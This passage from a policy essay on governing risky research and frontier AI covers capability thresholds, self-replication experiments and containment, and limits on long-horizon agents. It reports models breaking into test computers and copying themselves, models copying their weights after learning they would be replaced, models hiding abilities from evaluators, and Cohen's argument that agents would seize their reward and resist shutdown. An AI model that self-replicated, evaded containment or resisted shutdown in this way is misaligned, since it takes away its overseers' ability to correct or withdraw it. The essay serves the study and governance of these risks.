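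NIH defended the suspensions in a post that OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. NIH said leaders had asked staff at its infectious-disease institute to list every project that could meet the definition, but the staff then removed projects they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies after NIH reviewers had cleared them. The two accounts are compatible. Memoli treated possible danger as enough reason to pause a project, while the staff thought they should first use their expertise to judge whether it was safe.

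This pause on every doubtful project has not been short, though a short one might be a sensible precaution. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from July, kept the projects on hold until the agency had issued guidance and the new review body existed. The guidance was due in mid-November. Later that month, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still showed the projects as paused and told institutions to watch for guidance. The review body may eventually release many of them, so the suspensions are better evidence of what can happen when cautious officials apply a vague definition than of how the finished system will work.

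Penalties can also discourage work that officials would have allowed. Suppose a laboratory receives $2 million a year in federal funds and is considering a harmless project worth $400,000. If there is a 5 percent chance that officials will later call the project a violation and bar the laboratory from funding for five years, the expected loss is 0.05 × $10 million, or $500,000, and the laboratory is better off dropping the project. If clearer wording cut that chance to 2 percent, the expected loss would fall to $200,000 and the project would be worth doing. Allen Segal of ASM would rather the country reduce the danger by investing in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

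Endpoint rules are attractive largely because they should leave harmless work alone, but they can do so only if people can tell beforehand which work leads to the endpoint. This is easy with a ban on creating a mirror organism, since nobody studying tuberculosis will create one by accident. But researchers can't reliably tell beforehand whether an experiment will make a pathogen more harmful, so a ban on that result can affect as much harmless work as a restriction on materials.

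### Capability thresholds for AI

AI developers can sometimes make an endpoint less vague by testing for it. A company starts from a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and describes an ability that would let its model contribute seriously to that harm. It then designs tests for the ability, decides which results count as reaching the capability threshold, and commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches it. The company repeats the tests as its models improve.

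Anthropic had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological and similar weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had this ability, though it had not established that it did. It therefore released the model with filters against dangerous requests about such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the weights.

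Like other endpoint rules, a threshold of this kind applies however the developer reached the result, so it covers methods that use too few chips or too little data to be caught by limits on either. It does not restrict models below the threshold, however much computing power went into them. The safeguards for a model that reaches the threshold can also be narrow. For example, a developer can filter questions about weapons while leaving the rest of biology available, and can give vetted researchers wider access.

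A more recent case is Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In its amended S-1 securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The word "expected" makes the rule apply before the result occurs, as the words "substantial risk" do in the biology policy.

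Acting on a forecast gives the company more time, but it makes the trigger harder for outsiders to check. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers to speed up. Readers therefore have to rely on the judgement of the company and its evaluator, which they would not have to do if the trigger were a count of chips.

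### Four risks and many sources in the European code

European rules separate results from precursors more explicitly. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable general-purpose models and names four risks that developers must always assess:

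- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents
- loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The code separately lists a model's abilities as sources of risk, including the ability to act autonomously, plan over long periods, evade human oversight, copy itself, and automate AI research. Other sources are a model's tendencies, such as deceiving its users, and its circumstances, such as its access to tools or how easily someone could steal its weights. A developer has to consider these sources when it works out how one of the four harms might come about. The code forbids none of these sources, so a highly autonomous model can go on sale if the developer finds the resulting risks acceptable.

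This arrangement suits autonomy well, because the same ability can serve an office assistant or a system that people can't stop, depending on the safeguards and the model's other abilities. An automatic ban on autonomy would block both. The drawback is that the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable. Under the code, a company writes its own criteria for this, although it has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

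To apply its criteria, a company divides each risk into measurable levels, which the code calls tiers. It must define these at least partly by what a model can do. For biological weapons, a test can come fairly close to the endpoint by measuring how much a model helps people with relevant tasks. But nobody can safely test for loss of control by letting it happen, so a developer has to look for abilities that would make it possible, such as escaping oversight or self-copying. In practice, a rule about loss of control therefore becomes a rule about its precursors. It differs from an ordinary precursor rule mainly because the developer may still argue that other safeguards make the precursor acceptable.

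### Finding the ability before it is dangerous

Tests of a finished model can only find abilities the model already has. By then, a thief may copy the weights, and the company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks. Delaying the public release prevents neither. The problem is worse if the first model with a dangerous ability could itself cause the harm, much as Kalra and colleagues feared that containment might fail during the first successful mirror-life experiment. Tests can also miss abilities that users later bring out with better instructions or tools.

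Developers reply that tests can give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. Under Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company would test its models each time their *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) grew fourfold. It aimed to set its tests so that a model that passed them would still need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Since the next test would come after a fourfold increase, training could continue safely while the evaluators worked.

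Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses an *alert threshold*, a test result which signals that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. In 2025, the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the dangerous level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The European code also requires a safety margin, which must allow for tests that underestimate a model, improvements after the tests, and safeguards that work less well than planned. The code also requires developers to estimate when they will reach the next tier.

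These measures resolve much of the objection, as long as abilities grow gradually and in step with something the developer can measure. A sudden jump in ability could cross the whole margin between one test and the next. Faster progress also shortens the warning. A sixfold margin in effective compute would last about fifteen months if effective compute grew fourfold every year, but less than eight months if it grew sixteenfold. A developer whose research is accelerating therefore needs wider margins to keep the same time for building safeguards.

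Wider margins place safeguards on models that don't have the dangerous ability. With a very wide margin, almost any capable model would trigger the safeguards, and the threshold would restrict as much harmless use as a limit on computing power would. Wider margins are easier to justify for an irreversible harm than for one that a company can repair by withdrawing its model.

### Limits on overall ability

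Capability thresholds also cover only the dangerous abilities that somebody has thought of in advance. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a broader limit, under which AI laboratories would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

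A limit on overall ability would cover dangers that nobody has listed, including those that only a system far more capable than its testers would find. Luuk objects that if one developer holds back, another will go ahead. The limit would partly address this, because the participating laboratories would all stop at the same level, but it would not restrain laboratories that refused to join.

Such an agreement needs a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word, or piece of a word, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the score depends on the probability that it gave to the one that actually came next. For a text of *N* pieces with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

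perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*)

If a model gives the two pieces of a very short text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their product is 0.0625 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity is practical because it produces one number instead of hundreds of test results, and developers can measure it before they teach a model to use tools or act on its own. For years it also improved fairly predictably as training grew, so a laboratory could estimate a model's score before building it. A limit based on such estimates would avoid the main weakness of capability tests, but the estimates may have become less reliable. Using figures that OpenAI published, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that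 the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard forecasts would have suggested a slowdown.

It is also hard to relate perplexity to a limit defined by human ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even fairly small models of the time predicted text better than people did. Those models were far worse than people at most useful work. Someone would therefore have to decide how perplexity corresponds to degrees of superiority over people in research, persuasion or hacking, and that would require the kind of capability tests that perplexity was supposed to replace.

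Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures for the measure and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. They can also give it tools or more time to think. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

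Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game. For example, the score depends on which text the evaluators choose, and a model does better on text that resembles its training data. A secret test set and independent evaluators could make some manipulation harder, but perplexity would still leave some abilities unmeasured.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that the limit would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the permitted perplexity could keep improving its models this way without breaking the agreement, much as drug makers switched to other ingredients when governments restricted pseudoephedrine. Reinforcement learning could also be worse for safety, because rewarding success can teach a model to satisfy whoever grades the task instead of doing what its users want.

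This objection applies more to perplexity than to limiting overall ability. Kaplan also reports that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in what models can do, which suggests that a limit on computing power alone would miss much of the progress. An agreement could combine perplexity with tests of finished models on long and varied tasks, so that a laboratory couldn't escape the limit simply by changing its training method. But the tests would again come after the ability existed, and the laboratories would have to agree on how to weight each one.

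## Restricting AI systems that can copy themselves

A cap on overall ability would hold back a great deal of useful work. Some scientists have proposed a narrower limit on autonomous replication, or self-copying without human help. They single it out because most other safety plans rely on withdrawing the model as a last resort. A developer can withdraw a model that deceives its users or turns out to have dangerous knowledge of pathogens, but only while the developer controls every computer on which the model runs. Researchers warn in Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) that shutting down one machine is no longer enough once working copies exist elsewhere.

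Defenders quickly become less likely to remove every copy as the number of copies grows, and any copy they miss can start copying itself again. Suppose they have a 99 percent chance of finding and removing each copy. They would remove all of 10 copies about 90 percent of the time, but all of 500 copies less than 1 percent of the time.

Defenders can stop an AI system from spreading without making it impossible for the system to copy itself. As with an infection, the number of copies keeps growing only if each one makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. Below that rate, the copies eventually die out, even if some of them succeed in spreading.

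### Where the harm begins

Autonomous replication can be a step towards a dangerous outcome or the outcome itself, depending on how far it has gone. The ability to replicate harms nobody by itself, and staff can shut down a single unauthorised copy if they find it in time. But once copies multiply faster than people can remove them, humans can no longer stop the system, whatever it does next.

Published definitions fall at different points on this path. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a system as self-replicating once it sets up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires much more, including surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing illegal acts that together cause severe harm. A system could meet the first definition in a laboratory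 test and still fall far short of OpenAI's, which explains part of the disagreement over whether AI can already self-replicate.

How much harm a self-copying model could do depends on its other abilities. Self-spreading malware is a familiar problem, and a weak model that copied itself might be little worse. A model that could also find new ways into computers, earn money or help with weapons would be more dangerous. The case for treating replication separately is that it makes a model's other dangerous abilities harder to contain.

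### Ability, act and permission

A rule could forbid AI systems from being able to replicate, from replicating at all, or from replicating without permission. The best-known early wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing that March, holds that AI systems should not "be able to" copy or improve themselves, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, unless a person explicitly approves and helps.

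Because of the words "be able to", the rule restricts the ability to copy. The drafters' line on power-seeking restricts actions instead, since under it no system should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly. The copying rule also requires both approval and assistance, so a person would have to take part in the copying as well as agree to it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with the support of more than 300 prominent figures, deliberately endorses no particular red line, but its examples include a ban on developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Like the Beijing wording, this targets ability, but it puts the duty on developers and does not require human assistance. A company whose AI agents delegate work to copies of themselves could authorise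 this copying in advance under the Call's wording, whereas the Beijing wording seems to require human help each time.

Both texts have the same difficulty, because a system that can copy itself with permission can usually do so without it, unless something stops it. The wording could therefore mean either that developers must not build systems with the skills to copy themselves, or that they must put barriers around systems that have those skills. The skills are largely those of a good programmer or system administrator, so the stricter reading would forbid much of what customers want. The looser reading would preserve those uses, but a thief who took the weights could run the system without the barriers.

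It is also unclear whose permission counts. A criminal who orders a model to spread across other people's computers has authorised it in the ordinary sense. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts worry more about cybercriminals using AI agents this way than about systems that act out of control on their own. A workable rule would have to require consent from the owner of the receiving computer, and probably from whoever is responsible for the model.

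*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes legal infrastructure that would restrict self-copying only when an agent lacks permission. An agent could create copies or subordinate agents as long as each one was registered. The organisation using the agent would set the rules beforehand, since agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to decide each case. An unregistered copy could not take part in transactions that the system governs, and the law could make a responsible person or company liable for whatever the copy did.

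This approach would cause the least spillover. Copying is routine in computing, where automatic systems start more copies of a service when demand rises and close them when it falls, but hardly anyone has a legitimate need for unauthorised copies. Registration, however, mainly constrains agents that do lawful business. It could make it harder for a runaway system to earn money, but it would not stop one that ran on hijacked machines. Liability has the weakness Shavell identified, which is that no company could pay for a catastrophe.

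### The end-2026 deadline

The Call asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement already in operation, by the end of 2026. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. In a timetable last updated before July 2026, the organisers themselves expected only a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by willing governments launching them, by then.

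The organisers had also suggested that countries endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. In their account of progress, they describe a meeting they held during the summit but don't mention any endorsement. By then they had organised six workshops in five countries and spoken with diplomats from more than twenty. Loss of control came up as an unacceptable risk at every workshop, so the campaign found broad agreement on the outcome to prevent. Agreeing on which steps towards it to forbid is harder, as it was with mirror life.

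### From component tests to working copies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a test called RepliBench in 2025 to measure replication in parts. Its 20 tasks cover four areas:

- obtaining a model's weights
- obtaining computing resources
- copying the model onto them
- keeping access to them

The tasks are simplified versions of what a system would have to do in the real world. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had exceeded 60 percent. Models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

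A system can score well on each step of copying itself and still be unlikely to complete them all. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four necessary steps, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. The Institute therefore thought that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, and it had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems built on openly available models had copied themselves without human help, and declared that AI had surpassed the "self-replicating red line". In the team's follow-up work in 2025, one fairly small model succeeded in 70 percent of attempts.

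The main criticism of the Fudan experiment is that the researchers gave the system direct access to the computer that was to receive the copy, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The system didn't have to find a machine, pay for one or break into one, and no one was trying to remove it. The experiment is good evidence that a model can do the copying, which meets a narrow definition of replication, but it didn't test most of what would make the copies hard to stop.

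Air and colleagues, at the American non-profit Palisade Research, added one of the missing steps in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a test computer and set up a working AI model on it. The table shows how often successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI succeeded, excluding attempts in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
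| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Because these models' weights stay on their developers' servers, the researchers gave them an openly available model, Alibaba's Qwen, to install instead of their own weights. The open models did copy their own weights, and the best of them succeeded in 33 percent of attempts while running on a single data-centre chip. In a separate demonstration, one such model spread through a chain of three further computers on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next without human help.

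GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 attempts, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33 to 15 percent. Refusals are a safeguard when a company controls the model, but people who download an open model can train it not to refuse.

The test computers were deliberately easy targets, each with a known type of weakness and no further defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the same reporters that "we're rapidly approaching the point" where no one could shut down a rogue AI. Both could be right, because Ladish was describing the trend rather than this test.

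In the infection model, a copy with a success rate of 33 percent needs about three attempts to replace itself. If better defences cut that rate to 3 percent, it needs about 33, and each failed attempt is another chance for somebody to notice. But the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and several newer versions have been released since. Defences that rely on models being unreliable could therefore quickly become less effective.

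These results show what models can do when researchers ask them to replicate. The evidence on whether models would try on their own is weaker. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure, and others in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights after learning that they would be replaced. Those scenarios gave the models a strong reason to copy themselves, so they don't conflict with the Institute's report that it had seen no spontaneous attempts.

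### What the October 2026 review adds

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to people losing control of AI. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured its intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The review rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", its weakest grade, because the Fudan team's 2025 study and RepliBench gave conflicting results.

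The findings conflict less than the grade suggests, because the Fudan team tested whether a system could copy itself once it had access, while RepliBench also tested whether it could obtain what it needed. A model can easily pass one test and fail the other. The review covers only studies found by August 2025 and models from before mid-2025, so it leaves out Palisade's experiment. That experiment would strengthen the evidence that models can copy themselves, though it too did not test whether they could pay for computers or evade people looking for the copies.

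Uuk and colleagues stress that a weak grade describes the evidence, not the probability of harm. Researchers may never get better evidence about the most dangerous properties, because realistic tests would be too dangerous to run, as with mirror bacteria.

The review therefore recommends continuing to monitor the enabling components, particularly as models become more autonomous. Waiting for incidents would not be enough, because in the worst cases people might not detect, trace or recover from one. Uuk and colleagues add that testing each property alone can mislead, because properties may reinforce one another. For example, a model that recognises tests might hide its ability to replicate.

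Monitoring components is far less burdensome than forbidding them, and it can show which one is preventing a system from copying itself. In RepliBench, the later steps were the bottleneck in 2025. A developer that tracked only the average score could miss when a model became able to complete the last of them.

### Why developers gave up the threshold

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that showed certain early signs of being able to copy itself would have needed the company's stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this rule with a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic then does more tests and prepares safeguards faster, but isn't automatically required to apply them.

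Anthropic said it adopted the old threshold to have some limit while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that the abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3. This is an argument that the threshold was too low, and a higher one could still be justified.

The company has since moved further away from the idea. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on 8 July, has two entries on chemical and biological weapons, one on automated research, one on misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and none on replication. The entry on misaligned systems comes closest, but it concerns sabotage by models that stay where they are deployed. These are models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, such as models used inside AI companies.

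OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split up a category called model autonomy that had included replication. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, in which a model that reaches a threshold must have safeguards before release. Autonomous replication became a research category, which commits the company to studying the danger and developing better tests. Air and colleagues confirmed in May 2026 that replication no longer determined whether OpenAI could release a model.

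OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to causing harm. That harm must be severe, new in the sense that existing tools could not cause it, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough. Its definition also excludes harm that depends on abilities in another tracked category, so a model that spread by hacking would fall under the cybersecurity rules.

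Critics objected to both decisions. A commentary on LessWrong, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, complains that the checkpoint commits the company to look more closely but not to take any particular action. This is mostly right, although Anthropic did aim to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. The change mattered less in practice because the company activated ASL-3 anyway in 2025 because of concerns about biological weapons.

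*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary on the same site, rejects the principle behind OpenAI's decision. It argues that defending only against "moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, especially with replication. The objection has merit because the harm could be permanent, and a company that waits for a detailed account of it may wait too long. But a threshold needs safeguards that match the danger, and it is hard to know which safeguards would help if no one can describe how the harm would happen.

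The developers' approach is consistent with treating replication as a precursor. They restrict models that could harm people, for example by helping with a weapon or attacking a network, and treat copying as something that makes those harms worse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets risk levels for loss of control, which replication might lead to. This approach misses a model that can spread but falls below every other threshold. Such a model might do little damage at first, but no one could withdraw it if people later found more dangerous uses for it.

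### Taking away the opportunity

A developer can leave a model's ability to copy itself intact and remove the chance to use it. OpenAI did this after a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI reports that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The company's strongest models continually test the containment for gaps, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

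These rules restrict what Luuk calls control, the actions open to the model, without reducing its capability to copy itself. Their large practical advantage over a capability threshold is that they don't depend on a test result, so a model that hides its abilities from evaluators gets no extra internet access. They also apply during training, before anyone can test the finished model.

Detecting a problem quickly matters far more than having a fast switch. The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, and they are short compared with the almost one hour that the chain of copies in Palisade's experiment took for each new machine. But if staff took three hours to notice a problem, the whole chain could have finished before they acted.

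Containment interferes little with useful work during training, since developers can often replace the live internet with stored pages or simulated websites. It would interfere much more after release, because customers want agents that can browse, install software and use cloud services, and this access restores many of the opportunities that containment removed. Containment also binds only the company that adopts it. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that Anthropic's 2023 policy covered both containing the model and protecting it from theft, while the 2024 version covered only security.

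Developers of open models cannot withhold the opportunity to self-copy, because the weights are already public. Anyone trying to stop unauthorised copies has to act where the copies would run. Cloud companies are somewhat like DNA suppliers in that they can check who is renting their machines and cut off a customer. One RepliBench task tests whether a model can pass the identity checks needed to use financial services, which shows that such checks are a real obstacle and also that models may learn to get past them. A model that cannot rent machines could still run on hijacked computers. Preventing that depends on ordinary security at millions of organisations, which would be worth improving even if no AI system ever tried to escape.

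## Restricting AI systems that pursue long tasks alone

Some researchers want to restrict long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps while nobody is checking, because many accounts of how people might lose control of AI depend on it. For example, an AI system that copied itself onto a few machines and then stopped would be fairly easy to deal with. To stay out of human control, it would have to spend weeks finding new computers, avoiding the people looking for it and changing its plans when something failed.

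Some routes to loss of control don't require AI systems that can pursue long tasks alone. Companies and governments could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back, even if each system did only short tasks. A simple program can also spread without planning anything. But a system that deceives its developers, gathers resources and resists shutdown has to follow a plan over time, so removing this ability would block a large group of scenarios.

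### Why planning further ahead is more dangerous

In an interview with the Center for AI Policy recorded in September 2024, Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that a very advanced system trained by reinforcement learning would probably be extremely good at getting reward. The second is that getting as much reward as possible means removing anything that might interrupt the reward, including people who can switch the system off.

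An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a system earns 1 unit of reward a day by doing its job. It could instead spend 20 days, earning nothing, on seizing the mechanism that delivers the reward, and then give itself 2 units a day. If the system plans only 10 days ahead, the job earns 10 units and the attempt earns nothing. Over 1,000 days, the job earns 1,000 and the attempt earns 1,960. The totals are equal at 40 days, so a system that plans less than 40 days ahead gets more reward by doing its job.

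Cohen's full argument assumes that the system understands the world at least as well as people do, gathers information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and has some way to take over. It also assumes that the system considers it possible that tampering with its own reward would be worthwhile, and can test this without losing much. The assumption about tampering is the easiest to dispute, because training a system with rewards doesn't guarantee that it ends up wanting reward. Cohen grants that many people would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, but expects very capable reinforcement learners to be less reluctant.

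In 2024, Cohen considered language models only weak reinforcement learners and thought their strength came from imitating human text. That description fits current models less well. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The 2024 proposal

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed a rule to address this worry in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short 2024 article in *Science*.

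The rule covers *long-term planning agents*, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans they expect to better serve a given goal over a long period. Developers could build such an agent only if it would be too weak to escape human control. In the interview, Cohen also exempts systems that purely imitate people, because a perfect imitator's actions would be about as effective as a person's, however much computation went into choosing them.

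Cohen and colleagues don't think a test could show that a capable agent is safe to release. The test would have to give the agent either a real chance to escape or a fake one. A real chance is too dangerous because the agent might take it. If the chance is fake, an agent that recognises the test will behave well until its release. Cohen expects tricking agents to "work for a while" and then fail with the first agent that recognises the trick. By then, hundreds of papers might have reported success with agents that hadn't noticed it.

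A developer could test whether an agent can escape rather than whether it would. The proposal needs some judgement of this kind, and Cohen suggests that regulators list dangerous capabilities. But an agent that hides its intentions might also hide its abilities, and the developer would run the test only after building the agent.

The proposal would also put the resources for building these agents under "stringent controls", because if nobody can show that a finished agent is safe, the rule has to apply before the agent is built. Regulators would estimate how much computing power and what kind of training could produce a dangerous agent, and would require developers to report relevant work. Cohen calls computing power a crude proxy and gives no firm limit. He also accepts that the rule would block some harmless agents, because nobody can yet define precisely which ones are dangerous.

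The ban would end, or at least loosen, once researchers could show that an advanced planning agent was safe. This condition partly answers Charo's complaint about moratoriums with no stated end, but Cohen says that researchers have no roadmap for meeting it.

### Safer designs

A month later, *Science* also published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by a larger group that included Bengio, Hadfield, Russell and Hinton. They warned that companies were turning to general systems that act and pursue goals on their own, and that this could lead to an irreversible loss of control.

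Cohen has worked on designs that would weaken the incentive to take over. A *pessimistic* agent judges each action by its worst result under any explanation of the world that the agent finds plausible. A *myopic* agent cares only about reward within a short episode. In one version, the agent talks to a person in a sealed room, and the episode ends before the door can open. The agent may understand how its words will affect the outside world, but those effects can't change its reward. In a later talk, Cohen said that pessimism, myopia and human imitation all seem to make a system less capable. A company that adopted them could fall behind its rivals, so he concluded that countries would probably have to coordinate.

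Bengio has put more effort into an alternative to agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and answers questions without pursuing goals in the world. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio also suggested using it as a guardrail for agents. The Scientist AI would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The guardrail would let people keep using agents, but its protection depends on how well the Scientist AI predicts harm from actions nobody has seen before.

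Other proposals define the dangerous property differently. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, ask who controls the program. They describe five levels:

1. The model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a person wrote.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and how.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
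5. The model writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, oppose only the last level, which they call fully autonomous. They argue that the risk to people grows as users give up control, and that a system free to write and run any code could override human control altogether. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

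This line depends little on how long a task takes. A coding assistant that writes and runs a program in two minutes reaches the last level, while an agent that spends a week using a fixed set of tools doesn't. Writing and running code is also now an ordinary commercial use of AI. The definition is more workable if the emphasis is on "beyond predefined constraints", since a coding agent confined to a sealed test computer would then be permitted.

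In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the most acute risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) lie where high autonomy, generality and intelligence combine. He would not restrict autonomy by itself. A self-driving car lacks the full combination because it is autonomous but narrow, and so does a capable chatbot, which can be general but passive. Aguirre would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even if they had been careful. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

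Aguirre's version would cause less spillover than a ban on autonomy, because it lets developers choose which property to give up. But the most valuable products are moving toward having all three properties. Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay, so Aguirre adds court orders to halt dangerous work, limits on computing power and, eventually, licences.

### When an eight-hour limit would have been passed

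A legal limit must be set in terms of something measurable, and METR's *time horizon* is the obvious candidate. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agents' success to how long the tasks took people. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

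The best public models had a time horizon of about one hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Suppose a legislature had banned systems with a time horizon above eight hours. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, and the table shows when systems would cross the limit, as estimated by different methods.

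| Method | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|
| From one hour in March 2025, doubling every 7 months | December 2026 |
| From one hour in March 2025, doubling every 3.6 months | February 2026 |
| Back from 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months | May 2026 |
| METR's estimates for individual models | February 2026 |

In 2025, METR reported that AI time horizons had a long-run doubling time of seven months. A legislator relying on that figure would have expected 21 months to prepare but would have had about 11. The next milestones may also come sooner than the old trend implied. METR's original extrapolation put a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If time horizons keep growing from 27 hours at the current pace, they would reach that length around September 2027.

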